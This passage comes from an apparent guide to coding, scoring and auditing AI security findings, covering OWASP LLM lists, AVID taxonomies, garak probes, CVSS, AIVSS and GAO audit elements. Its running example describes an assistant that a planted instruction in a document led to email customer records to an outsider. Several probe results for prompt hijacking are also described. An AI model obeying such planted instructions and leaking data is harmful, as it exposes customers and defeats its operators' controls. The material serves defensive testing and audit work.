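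The counts can also depend heavily on what qualifies as an "incident". A public dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, which OWASP may or may not have used, had 7,725 entries in June 2026, close to OWASP's total. It includes published vulnerabilities and attacks that researchers demonstrated, and its documentation describes one entry for each probe in a tool that scans language models for flaws. A scanner with many injection probes would therefore raise the injection count even if nobody had been attacked. The dataset also excludes cases of bias with no security element.

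The evidence does not show which explanation matters most. Under-reporting and misclassification probably deserve more weight than OWASP gives them, since both would occur even if defences were poor. Citadelo goes too far in concluding that attackers are exploiting prompt injection less and less often in production, because a low count at one time cannot show a decline.

Misinformation had the opposite pattern and the widest gap on the list. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. OWASP takes this as a warning that people underestimate the risk now that programs act on models' answers. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that a coding assistant made up.

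The warning is sensible, but the high incident count for misinformation has the same problems as the low count for injection. Anyone can notice that a chatbot invented a court case, while recognising prompt injection usually takes technical evidence. Security practitioners may also have voted misinformation down because they regard wrong answers as another team's responsibility. OWASP discounts the incident record for injection but trusts it for misinformation. Both decisions may be right, but OWASP needs independent evidence for treating the two risks differently.

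For the company with the assistant, its own 12 leaks in 40 trials are much better evidence than either ranking.

### Why a code needs its edition

OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so a change in the ranking changes the meaning of the codes. A guide by the AI testing company Respan (2026) traces the entries through all three editions:

| Code | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
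| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
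| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

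Only LLM01 has kept the same name in every edition of the list. "LLM06" without a year could mean that a system leaks private data, has too much power, or can incur very high costs.

OWASP includes the year in its own codes, as in the page title *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, but others often omit it. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* uses the 2023 codes, with LLM06 for Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM08 for Excessive Agency. The incident dataset uses the 2025 edition, but the codes in its entries have no year. Anyone who merges those entries with findings coded in 2026 will get an incorrect table that looks consistent.

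Even a careful tester could have chosen the wrong edition of the OWASP list in August 2026. Eric (2026) found in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 and 12 August, although the new edition was already available on a separate resource page.

Suppose a company's testers record exactly the same findings every October, and a manager charts the number labelled "LLM06":

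| Month | Edition in use | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption | "LLM06" on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2023 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| October 2025 | 2025 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| October 2026 | 2026 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The chart shows the problem more than doubling and then falling by 80%, although nothing changed. If the company had introduced an approval step for email in September 2026, the manager might credit that step with the drop and stop looking for the ten remaining cases of excessive agency.

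A report should always give the code, the edition and the name, as in "LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency". This also applies to the agentic list, because OWASP could reorder it too. "OWASP Top 10 2026" is ambiguous because both lists have a 2026 edition.

Charting by name fixes most of the problem, but OWASP has also split, merged and widened entries. It split the 2023 entry for insecure plugins between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain, so somebody has to reread each old finding to decide where it belongs. It also merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption. When it renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure, it widened the entry to include tool descriptions and policy text that an application retrieves, so a rise in that category after August 2026 may only mean that more findings qualify. The safest method is to keep the original code in the record, add the new one beside it,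 and mark the change of edition on the chart.

### What a top-ten list is not

A list of ten broad risks leaves some vulnerabilities out. OWASP avoided adding categories in 2026 and put new problems into existing ones, for example by including instructions hidden in images under Prompt Injection. This keeps the list short but gives very different failures the same code. Ordinary flaws in AI products may have no suitable entry. The path traversal bug in DB-GPT does not belong on the LLM list unless the model's output supplied the file name, and OWASP's separate list for web applications is a better place to look.

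Neither list is a test plan. The entry for prompt injection does not specify how many documents to try, what counts as a failure or when to stop. OWASP has separate guides to AI testing and red teaming for that. Respan recommends naming the feature that exposes an application to each risk, then sorting the tests by the access they need. The assistant's tester could investigate prompt injection by submitting documents, but investigating Data and Model Poisoning would require access to the model's data and to information about how the company handles it.

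The 40 trials tested one planted instruction. They support a statement about LLM01 and, because the email went out unchecked, about LLM03. They provide no evidence about poisoning, so the report should mark LLM05 as "not tested". A supplier that claims to have "tested against the OWASP Top 10" should be able to say which tests it ran for each entry and which entries it could not test.

OWASP's lists are not compliance standards either, although Respan notes that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. A contract can also make a list binding, for instance by requiring the supplier to test its product against the list every year. Such a contract should specify the edition, what counts as adequate testing and what happens when a test fails. The 2026 LLM edition has an appendix linking its risks to nine other frameworks, but these links don't show that a company has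 met the frameworks' requirements.

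## Recording the effect and its severity

The customers whose records leaked care that an outsider has their data, not where OWASP ranks Excessive Agency. The report therefore needs a code for the leak itself and usually a measure of its severity.

### Why the effect has its own code

The same records could reach the same outsider in at least three ways:

- An attacker plants an instruction in a document, and the assistant obeys it.
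- The email tool has an ordinary bug and picks the wrong person from the address book.
- Nobody interferes, but the model misreads an employee's request and sends the records to the wrong company.

Engineers would repair the three leaks in different places, and only the planted instruction has an ATLAS technique, but the result for customers is the same. A company that files its findings only by cause would put the leaks under three headings and might not notice that customer data keeps getting out.

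Separate codes for effect and cause also help when nobody knows the cause. A leak can be obvious the day it happens, even if its cause takes weeks to find or is never found. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe two taxonomies that analysts apply to the same incidents, one for harms and one for technical causes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures. The second lets analysts mark a cause as known or only likely, because press reports seldom contain the technical details. Of more than 750 incidents, analysts had coded 214 for harm and 188 for cause.

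### AVID's effect codes

AVID is a good source of effect codes because it covers unintentional failures as well as attacks. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes an effect view for auditors, also called the SEP view after its domains, Security, Ethics and Performance. Each code starts with its domain's initial, followed by two digits for the category and two for the subcategory. For example, P0403 is Performance, category 04 (Safety), subcategory 03 (Socioeconomic safety).

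AVID's *Performance* lists these codes:

| Category | Code | Name | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0100 Data issues | P0101 | Data drift | The inputs no longer resemble earlier ones |
| | P0102 | Concept drift | The outcomes to be predicted have changed |
| | P0103 | Data entanglement | The model relies on coincidences or stand-ins for the real factor |
| | P0104 | Data quality issues | Data is missing or poor |
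| | P0105 | Feedback loops | The system's output affects the data that people later collect |
| P0200 Model issues | P0201 | Resilience/stability | Small changes to an input should not change the output |
| | P0202 | OOD generalization | The model should cope with data unlike its training data |
| | P0203 | Scaling | Training and use should cope with large volumes of data |
| | P0204 | Accuracy | The model should perform as well as people can realistically expect |
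| P0300 Privacy | P0301 | Anonymization | Hiding who the users are |
| | P0302 | Randomization | Adding noise to data to protect individuals |
| | P0303 | Encryption | Encrypting the data |
| P0400 Safety | P0401 | Psychological safety | Protection from unwanted content |
| | P0402 | Physical safety | Protection from a system's physical actions |
| | P0403 | Socioeconomic safety | Protection from harm to job prospects or social status |
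| | P0404 | Environmental safety | Protection from environmental harm |

Some of the names describe problems, such as "Data drift", while others describe qualities the system should have ("Accuracy") or safeguards ("Encryption"). A reader therefore has to work out that P0204 on a record means the model was not accurate enough. A sentence in plain words next to the code makes this clear.

AVID's Security and Ethics codes include these, all of which appear in published examples:

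| Code | Name | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| S0301 | Information Leak | A system reveals information it should have withheld |
| S0403 | Adversarial Example | Someone crafts an input to make the model misbehave |
| S0601 | Ingest Poisoning | Someone feeds harmful data to a system that learns from it |
| E0101 | Group Fairness | A system treats groups of people unequally |
| E0301 | Toxicity | A system produces abusive language |

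The assistant's leak fits P0300, which covers leaked user information. None of the three privacy subcategories fits, because the company's mistake had nothing to do with anonymizing, adding noise or encrypting. S0301 is a good second code because other people have used it to record leaks. The insulting poem fits E0301. The recruitment model, which had no good match in the OWASP lists, fits both E0101 and P0403.

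The effect view also includes some causes, though. Adversarial examples and poisoning are things an attacker does, and data drift is a reason a model might start making mistakes. An analyst who wants to keep effects and causes apart has to sort some of them by hand.

### The lifecycle view

The lifecycle view, the one for developers, borrows six stages from CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects:

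| Code | Stage | Example of the work |
|---|---|---|
| L01 | Business Understanding | Deciding what the system is for |
| L02 | Data Understanding | Examining the available data |
| L03 | Data Preparation | Selecting and cleaning the data |
| L04 | Model Development | Training the model |
| L05 | Evaluation | Testing it |
| L06 | Deployment | Putting it into use |

AVID classifies each risk by domain, category and stage, so an analyst can search the same records for all deployment failures or all fairness failures.

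These stages suit a company that trains its own model. The assistant's owner probably bought access to a finished one and did little or nothing in L02 to L04. It is also unclear whether the code should record the stage where a mistake arose or the stage where it was found. The mistake arose when someone gave the assistant unrestricted email during setup, which points to L06. If the tester found it before launch, L05 is just as defensible. The report should give one code with a short note, such as "L06 Deployment (where the permission was granted)".

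### What an AVID record contains

AVID-2026-R0212 carries both views. In this record, AVID (2026) describes a test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tester's finding would fit the same format:

| Field | AVID-2026-R0212 | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, served by Together AI | The assistant, with its version or the test dates |
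| Level | Model | System |
| Test | An attempt to get data out through web content | One planted document |
| Result | 0 of 2 attempts passed | 28 of 40 attempts passed |
| Effect view | S0301 Information Leak, S0403 Adversarial Example | P0300 Privacy, S0301 Information Leak |
| Lifecycle view | L05 Evaluation | L06 Deployment |
| Report type | Measurement | Measurement |

AVID introduces the numbers in its results as counts of failures, but the table in each record gives the attempts that *passed*, and the score is the percentage of passes. The assistant would score 70, which could look acceptable even though it gave away customer records 12 times. R0212 reports two failures in two attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 34% to 100% for the failure rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

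AVID's *Database* orders its four report types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An *issue* rests on one sample or a handful, and an *advisory* on a qualitative judgement of several incidents. A *measurement* has data and a metric, and it becomes a *detection* if the result is critical by some threshold or statistical test. If the company had decided before the test to accept a leak rate of at most 5%, the assistant's report could be a detection, because even the lower end of the interval for the leak rate is 18%.

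The year in a record's number can differ from the year the vulnerability was discovered. AVID-2026-R0001 concerns CVE-2024-0132 and gives a reporting date in September 2024, but "2026" is the year AVID numbered the record.

### The 2026 rebuild

When AVID started, analysts mapped every record to AVID's own taxonomy, and the database covered any kind of machine learning. Majumdar announced changes to both in 2026. AVID now covers only general-purpose AI: downloadable generative models, closed systems such as ChatGPT, the developer tools around them, and complete applications and agents. The 277 reports added with the rebuild came from automated test tools, companies such as Wiz and Mindgard, and published CVE records, including some for OpenClaw. They include dozens of jailbreaks, such as "Fortune Cookie Simulator" and "Haiku of Love", that would be unlikely to get CVE identifiers.

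The narrower scope fits the assistant well but may exclude the recruitment model. If the company trained a small model solely to score applications, the model's bias now falls outside AVID's scope, although the taxonomy still has a code for it. The same bias would be within scope if a general-purpose chatbot did the scoring, even though it would affect applicants in the same way.

AVID's own taxonomy is now one of several in a library. Majumdar says this is because no single scheme captures everything that can go wrong, and because professions already think in different terms: security teams in severity scores, policy teams in regulatory categories, and engineers in stages of development. AVID keeps one set of evidence and lets each group attach its own labels.

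The library uses a format from MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about cyber threats. AVID's *Schema* explains that a tag consists of a taxonomy, a broad category and a specific value. In "avid-effect:ethics:E0301", these are AVID's effect view, the Ethics domain and Toxicity. Any organisation can write its own taxonomy as a single file in this format and use it to tag the same records.

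The schema's example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users led into posting offensive messages in 2016. AVID gave it S0601 for the poisoning, E0101 and E0301 for unfair and abusive output, and L06 because it happened in public use. The cause and the effect therefore have separate codes in the record, so a computer can search for either one.

AVID already allowed outside taxonomies in this format before the rebuild, so the rebuild mainly changed their status. The change is a reasonable response to the number of competing schemes, but if one company tags its leaks only with AVID codes and another only with its own, nobody can count leaks across both without a table that matches the two sets of codes. A workable compromise is for everyone to use at least one common code and add whatever others they like.

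AVID's three-part tag has no place for a version number. If AVID changed the meaning of E0301, tags assigned before and after the change would look identical. IETF's *MISP taxonomy format* (2025), a draft specification, does require a version number, in the taxonomy's file.

### How test tools assign the codes

People do not choose most of these codes one record at a time. Many come from garak, an open-source program that scans language models for flaws. Its *probes* are sets of prompts that look for a particular flaw, and its *detectors* judge the model's answers. AVID's *garak* describes how the codes get from the program into the database:

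1. The programmer who writes a probe stores one or more MISP tags in its code.
2. garak sends the probe's prompts to a model, and a detector passes or fails each answer.
3. garak writes the model's details, the prompts and the results to a log file.
4. AVID's software turns the log into one or more reports.

One probe, promptinject.HijackHateHumans, tests whether a model can be made to abandon its task and print a hateful message. Kimi-K2 passed 98 of 256 attempts, so the hijack worked in 158, or 62%. AVID (2026) published the result as AVID-2026-R0198, with the codes S0403 and L05.

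The effect code belongs to the probe, so it is set before the test starts and does not depend on the result. A probe called LatentWhois hides an instruction in text that the model has to process, much like the tester's document. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B failed 1 of 168 attempts, according to AVID (2026), and Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it failed 44, according to another AVID record (2026). Both records have the effect code S0403, so a manager who counts records by code would count them equally.

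The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of model. In a March 2026 record, AVID gives two results for the same 256 attempts on a model from Essential AI. A detector for toxic comments passed 183 answers and a detector for particular trigger words passed 51, so the failure rate is 29% with the first and 80% with the second. The assistant's tester faces the same choice, because counting every summary that mentions the planted instruction would give a higher failure rate than counting only emails that leave the company.

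Automatically generated text can also be wrong. AVID (2026) describes the probe grandma.Win10 as an attempt to extract ethnic slurs by asking the model to play a grandmother, but the detector looks for Windows product keys and, judging by its name, so does the probe. Someone searching for hate speech would find this record and draw the wrong conclusion.

Automation also inflates counts. Reports R0125 to R0175 are 51 records about one model, each for a different probe.

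Giskard, another testing tool, works similarly. Its scan reports show AVID categories by default, and users can export an AVID report for each vulnerability found, according to older Giskard documentation (*AVID*). AVID has since added software that imports ATLAS case studies and CVE records, and an AI agent that drafts a report from a web address. Given the grandmother record, a person should read those drafts before publishing them.

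### Does "Adversarial Example" fit prompt injection?

AVID devised S0403 before prompt injection was common. The usual adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier misclassifies it, such as the road sign in the CWE entry. Prompt injection also uses an input crafted to make a model misbehave, but the model interprets the planted instruction correctly and wrongly follows it.

The code also describes the effect poorly. AVID (2026) uses S0403 for an attack that hid an instruction in text about the Eiffel Tower and succeeded in 41 of 256 attempts. The hateful messages have the same code. If garak's practice were followed, the assistant's leak would have it too, as would a planted instruction that deleted every file in the company. The code records that an attack took place, which the ATLAS and OWASP codes already do more precisely.

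R0212 is better because it also has S0301, so a reader can see that information leaked. But S0301 does not always mean that a secret was revealed. One garak probe uses it for a test of whether a model will print the signature of the EICAR file, a harmless file used to check antivirus software, and that signature is public.

Coding practice varies outside garak too. 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays people for reporting flaws in generative AI, gives an example in which someone impersonates an administrator and persuades a chatbot to disclose another customer's transaction history. This closely resembles the assistant's leak. 0DIN codes it as S0301 and its parent category S0300, "over-permissive API", but not as S0403. It also adds an ethics code for deliberative misinformation, which is hard to justify because the problem was the disclosure of true details.

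For the assistant, P0300 and S0301 are enough. The tester could add S0403 to help people who search AVID for prompt injection, but should not use it alone.

### Coding the leak in two harm taxonomies

AVID's codes suit engineers and testers, but policy staff more often use taxonomies of harm to people and society. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made one for the AI Incident Database. This taxonomy separates *tangible* harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from *intangible* harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that could still occur.

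The MIT AI Risk Repository has a wider scope, with more than 1,700 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, which range from privacy leaks to environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems. A separate causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

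The three leaks from the start of this section, plus a harmless test, could be coded like this:

| Case | AVID effect | CSET | MIT subdomain | MIT cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's instruction leaks real records | P0300, S0301 | Intangible, occurred | 2.1 | Human, intentional |
| Email tool's bug leaks real records | P0300, S0301 | Intangible, occurred | 2.1 | Human, unintentional |
| Model's own error leaks real records | P0300, S0301 | Intangible, occurred | 2.1 | AI, unintentional |
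| Planted instruction leaks invented records in a test | P0300, S0301 | Intangible, potential | 2.1 | Human, intentional |

MIT's subdomain 2.1 covers the loss of privacy when a system obtains, leaks or correctly infers sensitive information. The attack could also go under 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks, but that subdomain describes how the harm came about rather than the harm itself. The "Human" in the first row is debatable, because the attacker planted the instruction but the assistant sent the email. Under MIT's definitions, the analyst has to decide whose action caused the risk, and a note explaining that decision is more useful than the label.

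CSET's distinction between actual and potential harm is the most useful addition for a tester. If the 12 emails contained invented customers and went to an address the tester controlled, nobody lost any privacy, but AVID's codes would be the same if the leak were real. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database uses "issue" instead of "incident" for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and that the OECD calls something similar a "hazard". The assistant's report should therefore specify whether the records were real, since a reader could otherwise mistake a test for a breach.

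Harm taxonomies can also record who is harmed. The CSET taxonomy, described in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, has a field for the basis on which harm was unevenly distributed. For the recruitment model, that would be sex. Among the MIT subdomains, the recruitment model fits 1.1, unfair discrimination, and the insulting poem fits 1.2, exposure to toxic content.

None of these schemes settles how many harms to count. The assistant leaked records 12 times, but 12 database entries for one planted document would be tedious and misleading. The AI Incident Database treats such repeats as *variants*, which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. By that rule, the tester has one finding with 12 failures. If an attacker later used the document to steal 12 real customers' records, one entry could still be right, but it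 would have to give the number of customers.

### Scoring severity with CVSS

Harm categories don't show how severe a case is. An older version of CSET's taxonomy had a severity scale. According to the AI Incident Database, "critical" meant that many people died or nearly died, or that serious national or global disruption occurred or nearly occurred. The assistant's leak is far less severe than that, but it rates as "high" on the scale that security teams use.

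The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on how easily somebody can exploit it and how much that would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 uses a formula simple enough to work through by hand. Version 4.0, published in 2023, uses a lookup table instead and can give a different result for the same vulnerability.

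For the assistant, the tester might choose these values:

| Metric | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, because the attacker can send the document over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low, because the attacker can simply try again | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, because the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None, because the assistant reads documents by itself | 0.85 |
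| Scope | Unchanged, because the damage stays within the same system | – |
| Confidentiality | High, because customer records get out | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None | 0 |
| Availability | None | 0 |

The two parts of the score are then:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)) = 3.595

They add up to 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high".

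Several of the choices are open to argument, and each changes the score:

| Different choice | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The model's randomness makes the attack complexity high | 5.9 | Medium |
| The document leaks only a few unimportant records | 5.3 | Medium |
| An employee has to open the document or approve the email | 6.5 | Medium |
| The customer database counts as a separate system, so the scope changes | 8.6 | High |

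Two competent analysts could therefore score the same leak at 5.9 and 8.6 without either making an arithmetic error. Attack complexity is especially hard to score because language models are random. The metric covers conditions outside the attacker's control, and whether the model follows the attacker's instructions on a given attempt is arguably one of them. But the attacker can keep sending documents, so "low" seems the better choice.

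The formula doesn't include the failure rate, so an assistant that leaks on 3% of attempts gets the same score as one that leaks on 30%, unless the analyst moves the complexity from low to high. The score can therefore understate the benefit of a repair. An approval step that cut the leak rate from 30% to 3% would lower the score only from 7.5 to 6.5, and only because the attack would now need an employee's participation.

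CVSS also doesn't record how many customers are affected, so a "High" confidentiality impact could mean 50 customers or 5 million. A failure that harms none of the three security properties scores 0, however much other damage it does. The recruitment model could reject thousands of qualified women and still score 0.0. That score is correct for a system that measures security, but a spreadsheet sorted by CVSS would put the bias at the bottom.

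### What AIVSS tries to add

OWASP started the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to address such omissions. An early draft, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, argues that CVSS does not adequately capture attacks on a model's behaviour, changes to a model through retraining, or ethical harm such as discrimination. The draft focuses on language models and cloud services. Later versions can differ, so a report needs to give the AIVSS version with any score.

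The draft keeps four CVSS metrics for exploitability, with the values used above, and adds nine AI-specific factors. These include the sensitivity of the data, ethical implications, the importance of the system's decisions, and how well the organisation governs and monitors the system. Analysts rate each from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The name "Model Robustness" is therefore confusing, because a score of 0.8 means that small changes easily fool the model.

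The draft is a real improvement on CVSS for the recruitment model. It gives a score of 0.9 for bias to a system that consistently produces biased output against certain groups, while CVSS has no metric for bias. The draft also lets an organisation give more weight to societal impact. The gain is smaller for an agent like the assistant, because none of the nine factors is devoted to its tools or to what it can do without approval.

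A bigger problem is that the draft multiplies the nine factors together, then multiplies the result by up to 1.5 for a complex model. A system that rates 0.7 on all nine, which the draft counts as high or critical, gets a product of 0.7⁹, or about 0.04. Even with the largest multiplier, this part of its score only reaches 0.06 out of a possible 1.5. If any factor is 0, the product is 0, so a system with perfect governance would get no AI-specific severity, however sensitive its data. Adding or averaging the factors would avoid this.

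The score also depends on subjective ratings. The choice between 0.3 and 0.6 for the adaptability factor is largely up to the analyst, and choosing 0.6 doubles the product. Reporting the score to two decimal places makes it look more exact than it is.

The most useful severity entry therefore gives the score and the choices behind it. CVSS has a standard shorthand for these choices, called a vector string, which abbreviates each metric and the value chosen for it. The effect part of the report on the assistant might read: "The assistant sent customer records to an outside address in 12 of 40 trials. AVID: P0300 Privacy, S0301 Information Leak; L06 Deployment. CVSS 3.1: 7.5 High (AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N), scored for a successful attack. The score does not reflect the 30% leak rate." The tester should add whether the records were real and how many customers they concerned.

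## Working out what an audit needs from the finding

The report on the assistant now has codes for the weaknesses, the attack, the risks and the effect. An auditor still can't tell from these codes whether the company has broken a rule, because none of them specifies what the company was supposed to do.

### The four elements of an audit finding

The tester's finding records how the assistant failed. An *audit finding* compares what an organisation does with what it should do. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets rules for writing audit findings in *Government Auditing Standards*, its standards for auditors of government programmes, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. A private company's auditor usually doesn't have to follow it, but its method for writing findings works for any organisation.

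GAO's *Requirements* describes four elements:

| Element | Question it answers | What can feed it | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What should be the case? | A law, standard, contract or company policy | A client's contract forbids disclosing its records to third parties |
| Condition | What is the case? | The ATLAS technique and the test result | A planted instruction (AML.T0051.001) led to 12 leaks in 40 trials |
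| Cause | Why do the two differ? | The CWE code, plus the reason nobody caught the mistake | Nothing checks outgoing email (CWE-862) |
| Effect | What follows from the difference? | The AVID effect code | Customer records reach an outsider (P0300, S0301) |

The OWASP codes don't have their own row. They make a good heading for the finding, and they become part of the criteria only if a contract or policy requires tests against the OWASP list.

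Auditors determine the condition during the audit, so the tester's report is evidence of the condition and doesn't replace the auditor's own check. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, the provider may have changed the model since the test.

GAO defines the cause as whatever is responsible for the difference between the criteria and the condition, so the cause depends on the criteria. If the criterion is the client's contract, CWE-862 is a good start. If the criterion is a company policy that requires a security test of every agent before launch, and nobody tested the assistant, the cause might be that the launch checklist omits the test, which CWE has no code for.

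The common causes GAO lists include poorly designed policies, inconsistent implementation and factors beyond management's control. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents (CWE-1427) is largely beyond the company's control, but the company can add the missing check on email. An auditor who names only the model's weakness will struggle to recommend anything useful.

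The effect can be actual or potential, and a test with invented customers has only a potential effect.

Auditors don't always need all four elements. If a board asks only whether its agents can email outsiders, the auditor can answer by reporting the condition. But without criteria, an auditor can't conclude that the company did something wrong.

### What an auditor accepts as evidence

GAO requires evidence to be *sufficient*, meaning that there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person, and *appropriate*, meaning relevant, valid and reliable. The assistant's test could fail on any of these:

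- It is not relevant if the tester gave the assistant email permissions that it doesn't have in daily use.
- It is not valid as a measure of leaks if the tester counted summaries that merely mentioned the planted instruction.
- It is not reliable if nobody saved the outputs and a second tester gets very different results.

More trials don't make up for these faults. Four thousand trials on a version with the wrong permissions would still be weak evidence about the assistant that employees use.

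GAO generally considers an auditor's direct observation more reliable than indirect evidence, originals more reliable than copies, and evidence from an unbiased outsider more reliable than evidence from the management under audit. The auditor might therefore watch the tester repeat some of the trials. If an administrator says that outside email was always switched off, the auditor should check this against the configuration and the mail server's log. Records are also more reliable when the controls over them work, so a log that the assistant can edit is weaker evidence than one it can't.

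The sample also has to suit the question. Forty trials with one hostile document are a targeted sample, which is appropriate for testing whether such a document can cause a leak. They can't show how often the assistant leaked records last year. For that, the auditor needs to examine last year's outgoing emails, or a random sample of them.

### Missing, failed and overcome controls

An email to an outsider may mean that the company had no safeguard, that the safeguard failed, or that it worked properly and the attacker got past it anyway. The auditor has to find out which, because the repairs differ:

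| What the auditor finds | Kind of failure | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to approve outgoing email | Missing control | Add an approval step |
| The approver sees the subject line but not the attachment | Failed control: design | Show the whole message |
| The approval step exists, but the assistant's account bypasses it | Failed control: implementation | Route the account through the step |
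| An employee approves messages without reading them | Failed control: operation | Train the employee or reduce the workload |
| An employee checks carefully, but the records are hidden inside an ordinary-looking picture | Working control that the attacker overcame | Possibly a second control |

GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* treats a missing control as a kind of design deficiency. Reporting it separately is clearer for engineers, who would otherwise look for a faulty approval step that doesn't exist.

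A control can't operate effectively if its design or implementation is faulty, so the auditor checks the design first. To judge operation, the auditor asks whether people applied the control at the right times, how consistently they applied it, and who applied it. The auditor can't learn any of this from a written policy, but can from approval records. Even if all 60 outgoing emails in a random sample have a proper approval, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of emails without one extends to about 6%.

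The last row of the table is the hardest to judge. GAO says internal control gives "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee, so an attack can succeed without revealing a deficiency. But GAO also considers a control badly designed if it would not meet its objective even when it operates as designed. The auditor therefore needs to know the control's objective before deciding whether a successful attack reveals a deficiency.

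Suppose the company's filter for incoming documents has a stated objective of stopping at least 95% of planted instructions. One document that gets through could belong to the other 5%, even if it gets through every time. If the auditor tries 40 different documents, chosen to represent the attacks the company expects, and 12 get through, the interval for the miss rate is 18% to 45%, so the filter has missed its objective. If only 2 get through, the interval is about 1% to 17%, and the auditor needs to try more documents before deciding. The auditor can't test an objective such as "protect customer data" this way.

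An overcome control can also become deficient. GAO's examples of deficiencies include management's failure to assess a reported problem and then either correct it or conclude that it needs no correction. The hidden picture might be excusable the first time, but it would be much harder to excuse six months after the tester reported it.

When judging how significant a deficiency is, auditors consider the size of its likely impact, its likelihood and its nature. Unlike a severity score, this assessment can use the 30% leak rate, but the auditor also has to estimate how often anyone would try the attack.

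Stronger controls elsewhere don't necessarily compensate for a missing one. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes a way to calculate which attacks a system's controls leave open. An assessor inspects engineering records, such as configuration files, build logs and scan results, and scores each control from 0 to 3. The framework then uses ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations to rate how feasible each technique is, also from 0 to 3.

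They applied it to five open-source AI projects and then raised selected controls to the top score. In KServe, a tool for running models, the number of techniques with the lowest feasibility rose from 2 to 9. The worst-case risk did not change, because some techniques depended on controls that were still missing.

The improvement is partly built into the method, since Huang and colleagues designed the rules so that a stronger control can never make an attack look more feasible. The improvement isn't evidence that real attackers would fail more often, and they don't claim that the ratings show compliance with any certification scheme. The useful part for an auditor is the trail from each rating to a record that others can inspect.

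### Where the criteria come from

These sources differ in who has to follow them and in what a successful attack proves:

| Source | Who has to follow it | Is one successful attack non-compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The client's contract | The company that signed it | Yes, if it forbids any disclosure and real records leaked |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that want the certificate or have promised to follow the standard | Seldom by itself |
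| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 | Nobody, unless a contract, policy or other rule adopts them | No |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Companies that have adopted it or promised to follow it | Only if it reveals that a promised control is missing or deficient |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not automatically |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that want the certificate | It depends on the requirement and the test's pass mark |

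The contract is the simplest case because it forbids a result. A single leak breaches it, however good the company's controls were, but only if the records are real and not invented for a test. Most of the other sources concern what the company does to prevent, find and repair failures. Data-protection law may also apply if the leaked records are about people.

### Standards for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for an AI *management system*, the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. Annex A contains 38 controls on subjects such as impact assessment, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation decides which controls it needs and records its choices and reasons in a statement of applicability.

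None of the 38 controls is specifically about prompt injection. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, point out that the standard has no taxonomy of technical failures. An auditor can't look up CWE-1427 in it and has to ask which of the company's routines should have dealt with the problem. For the assistant, suitable evidence would include:

- a risk assessment that considers hostile documents
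- the statement of applicability
- test plans and results from before the launch
- logs that show somebody monitors the assistant
- a record of what the company did after the tester reported the leaks

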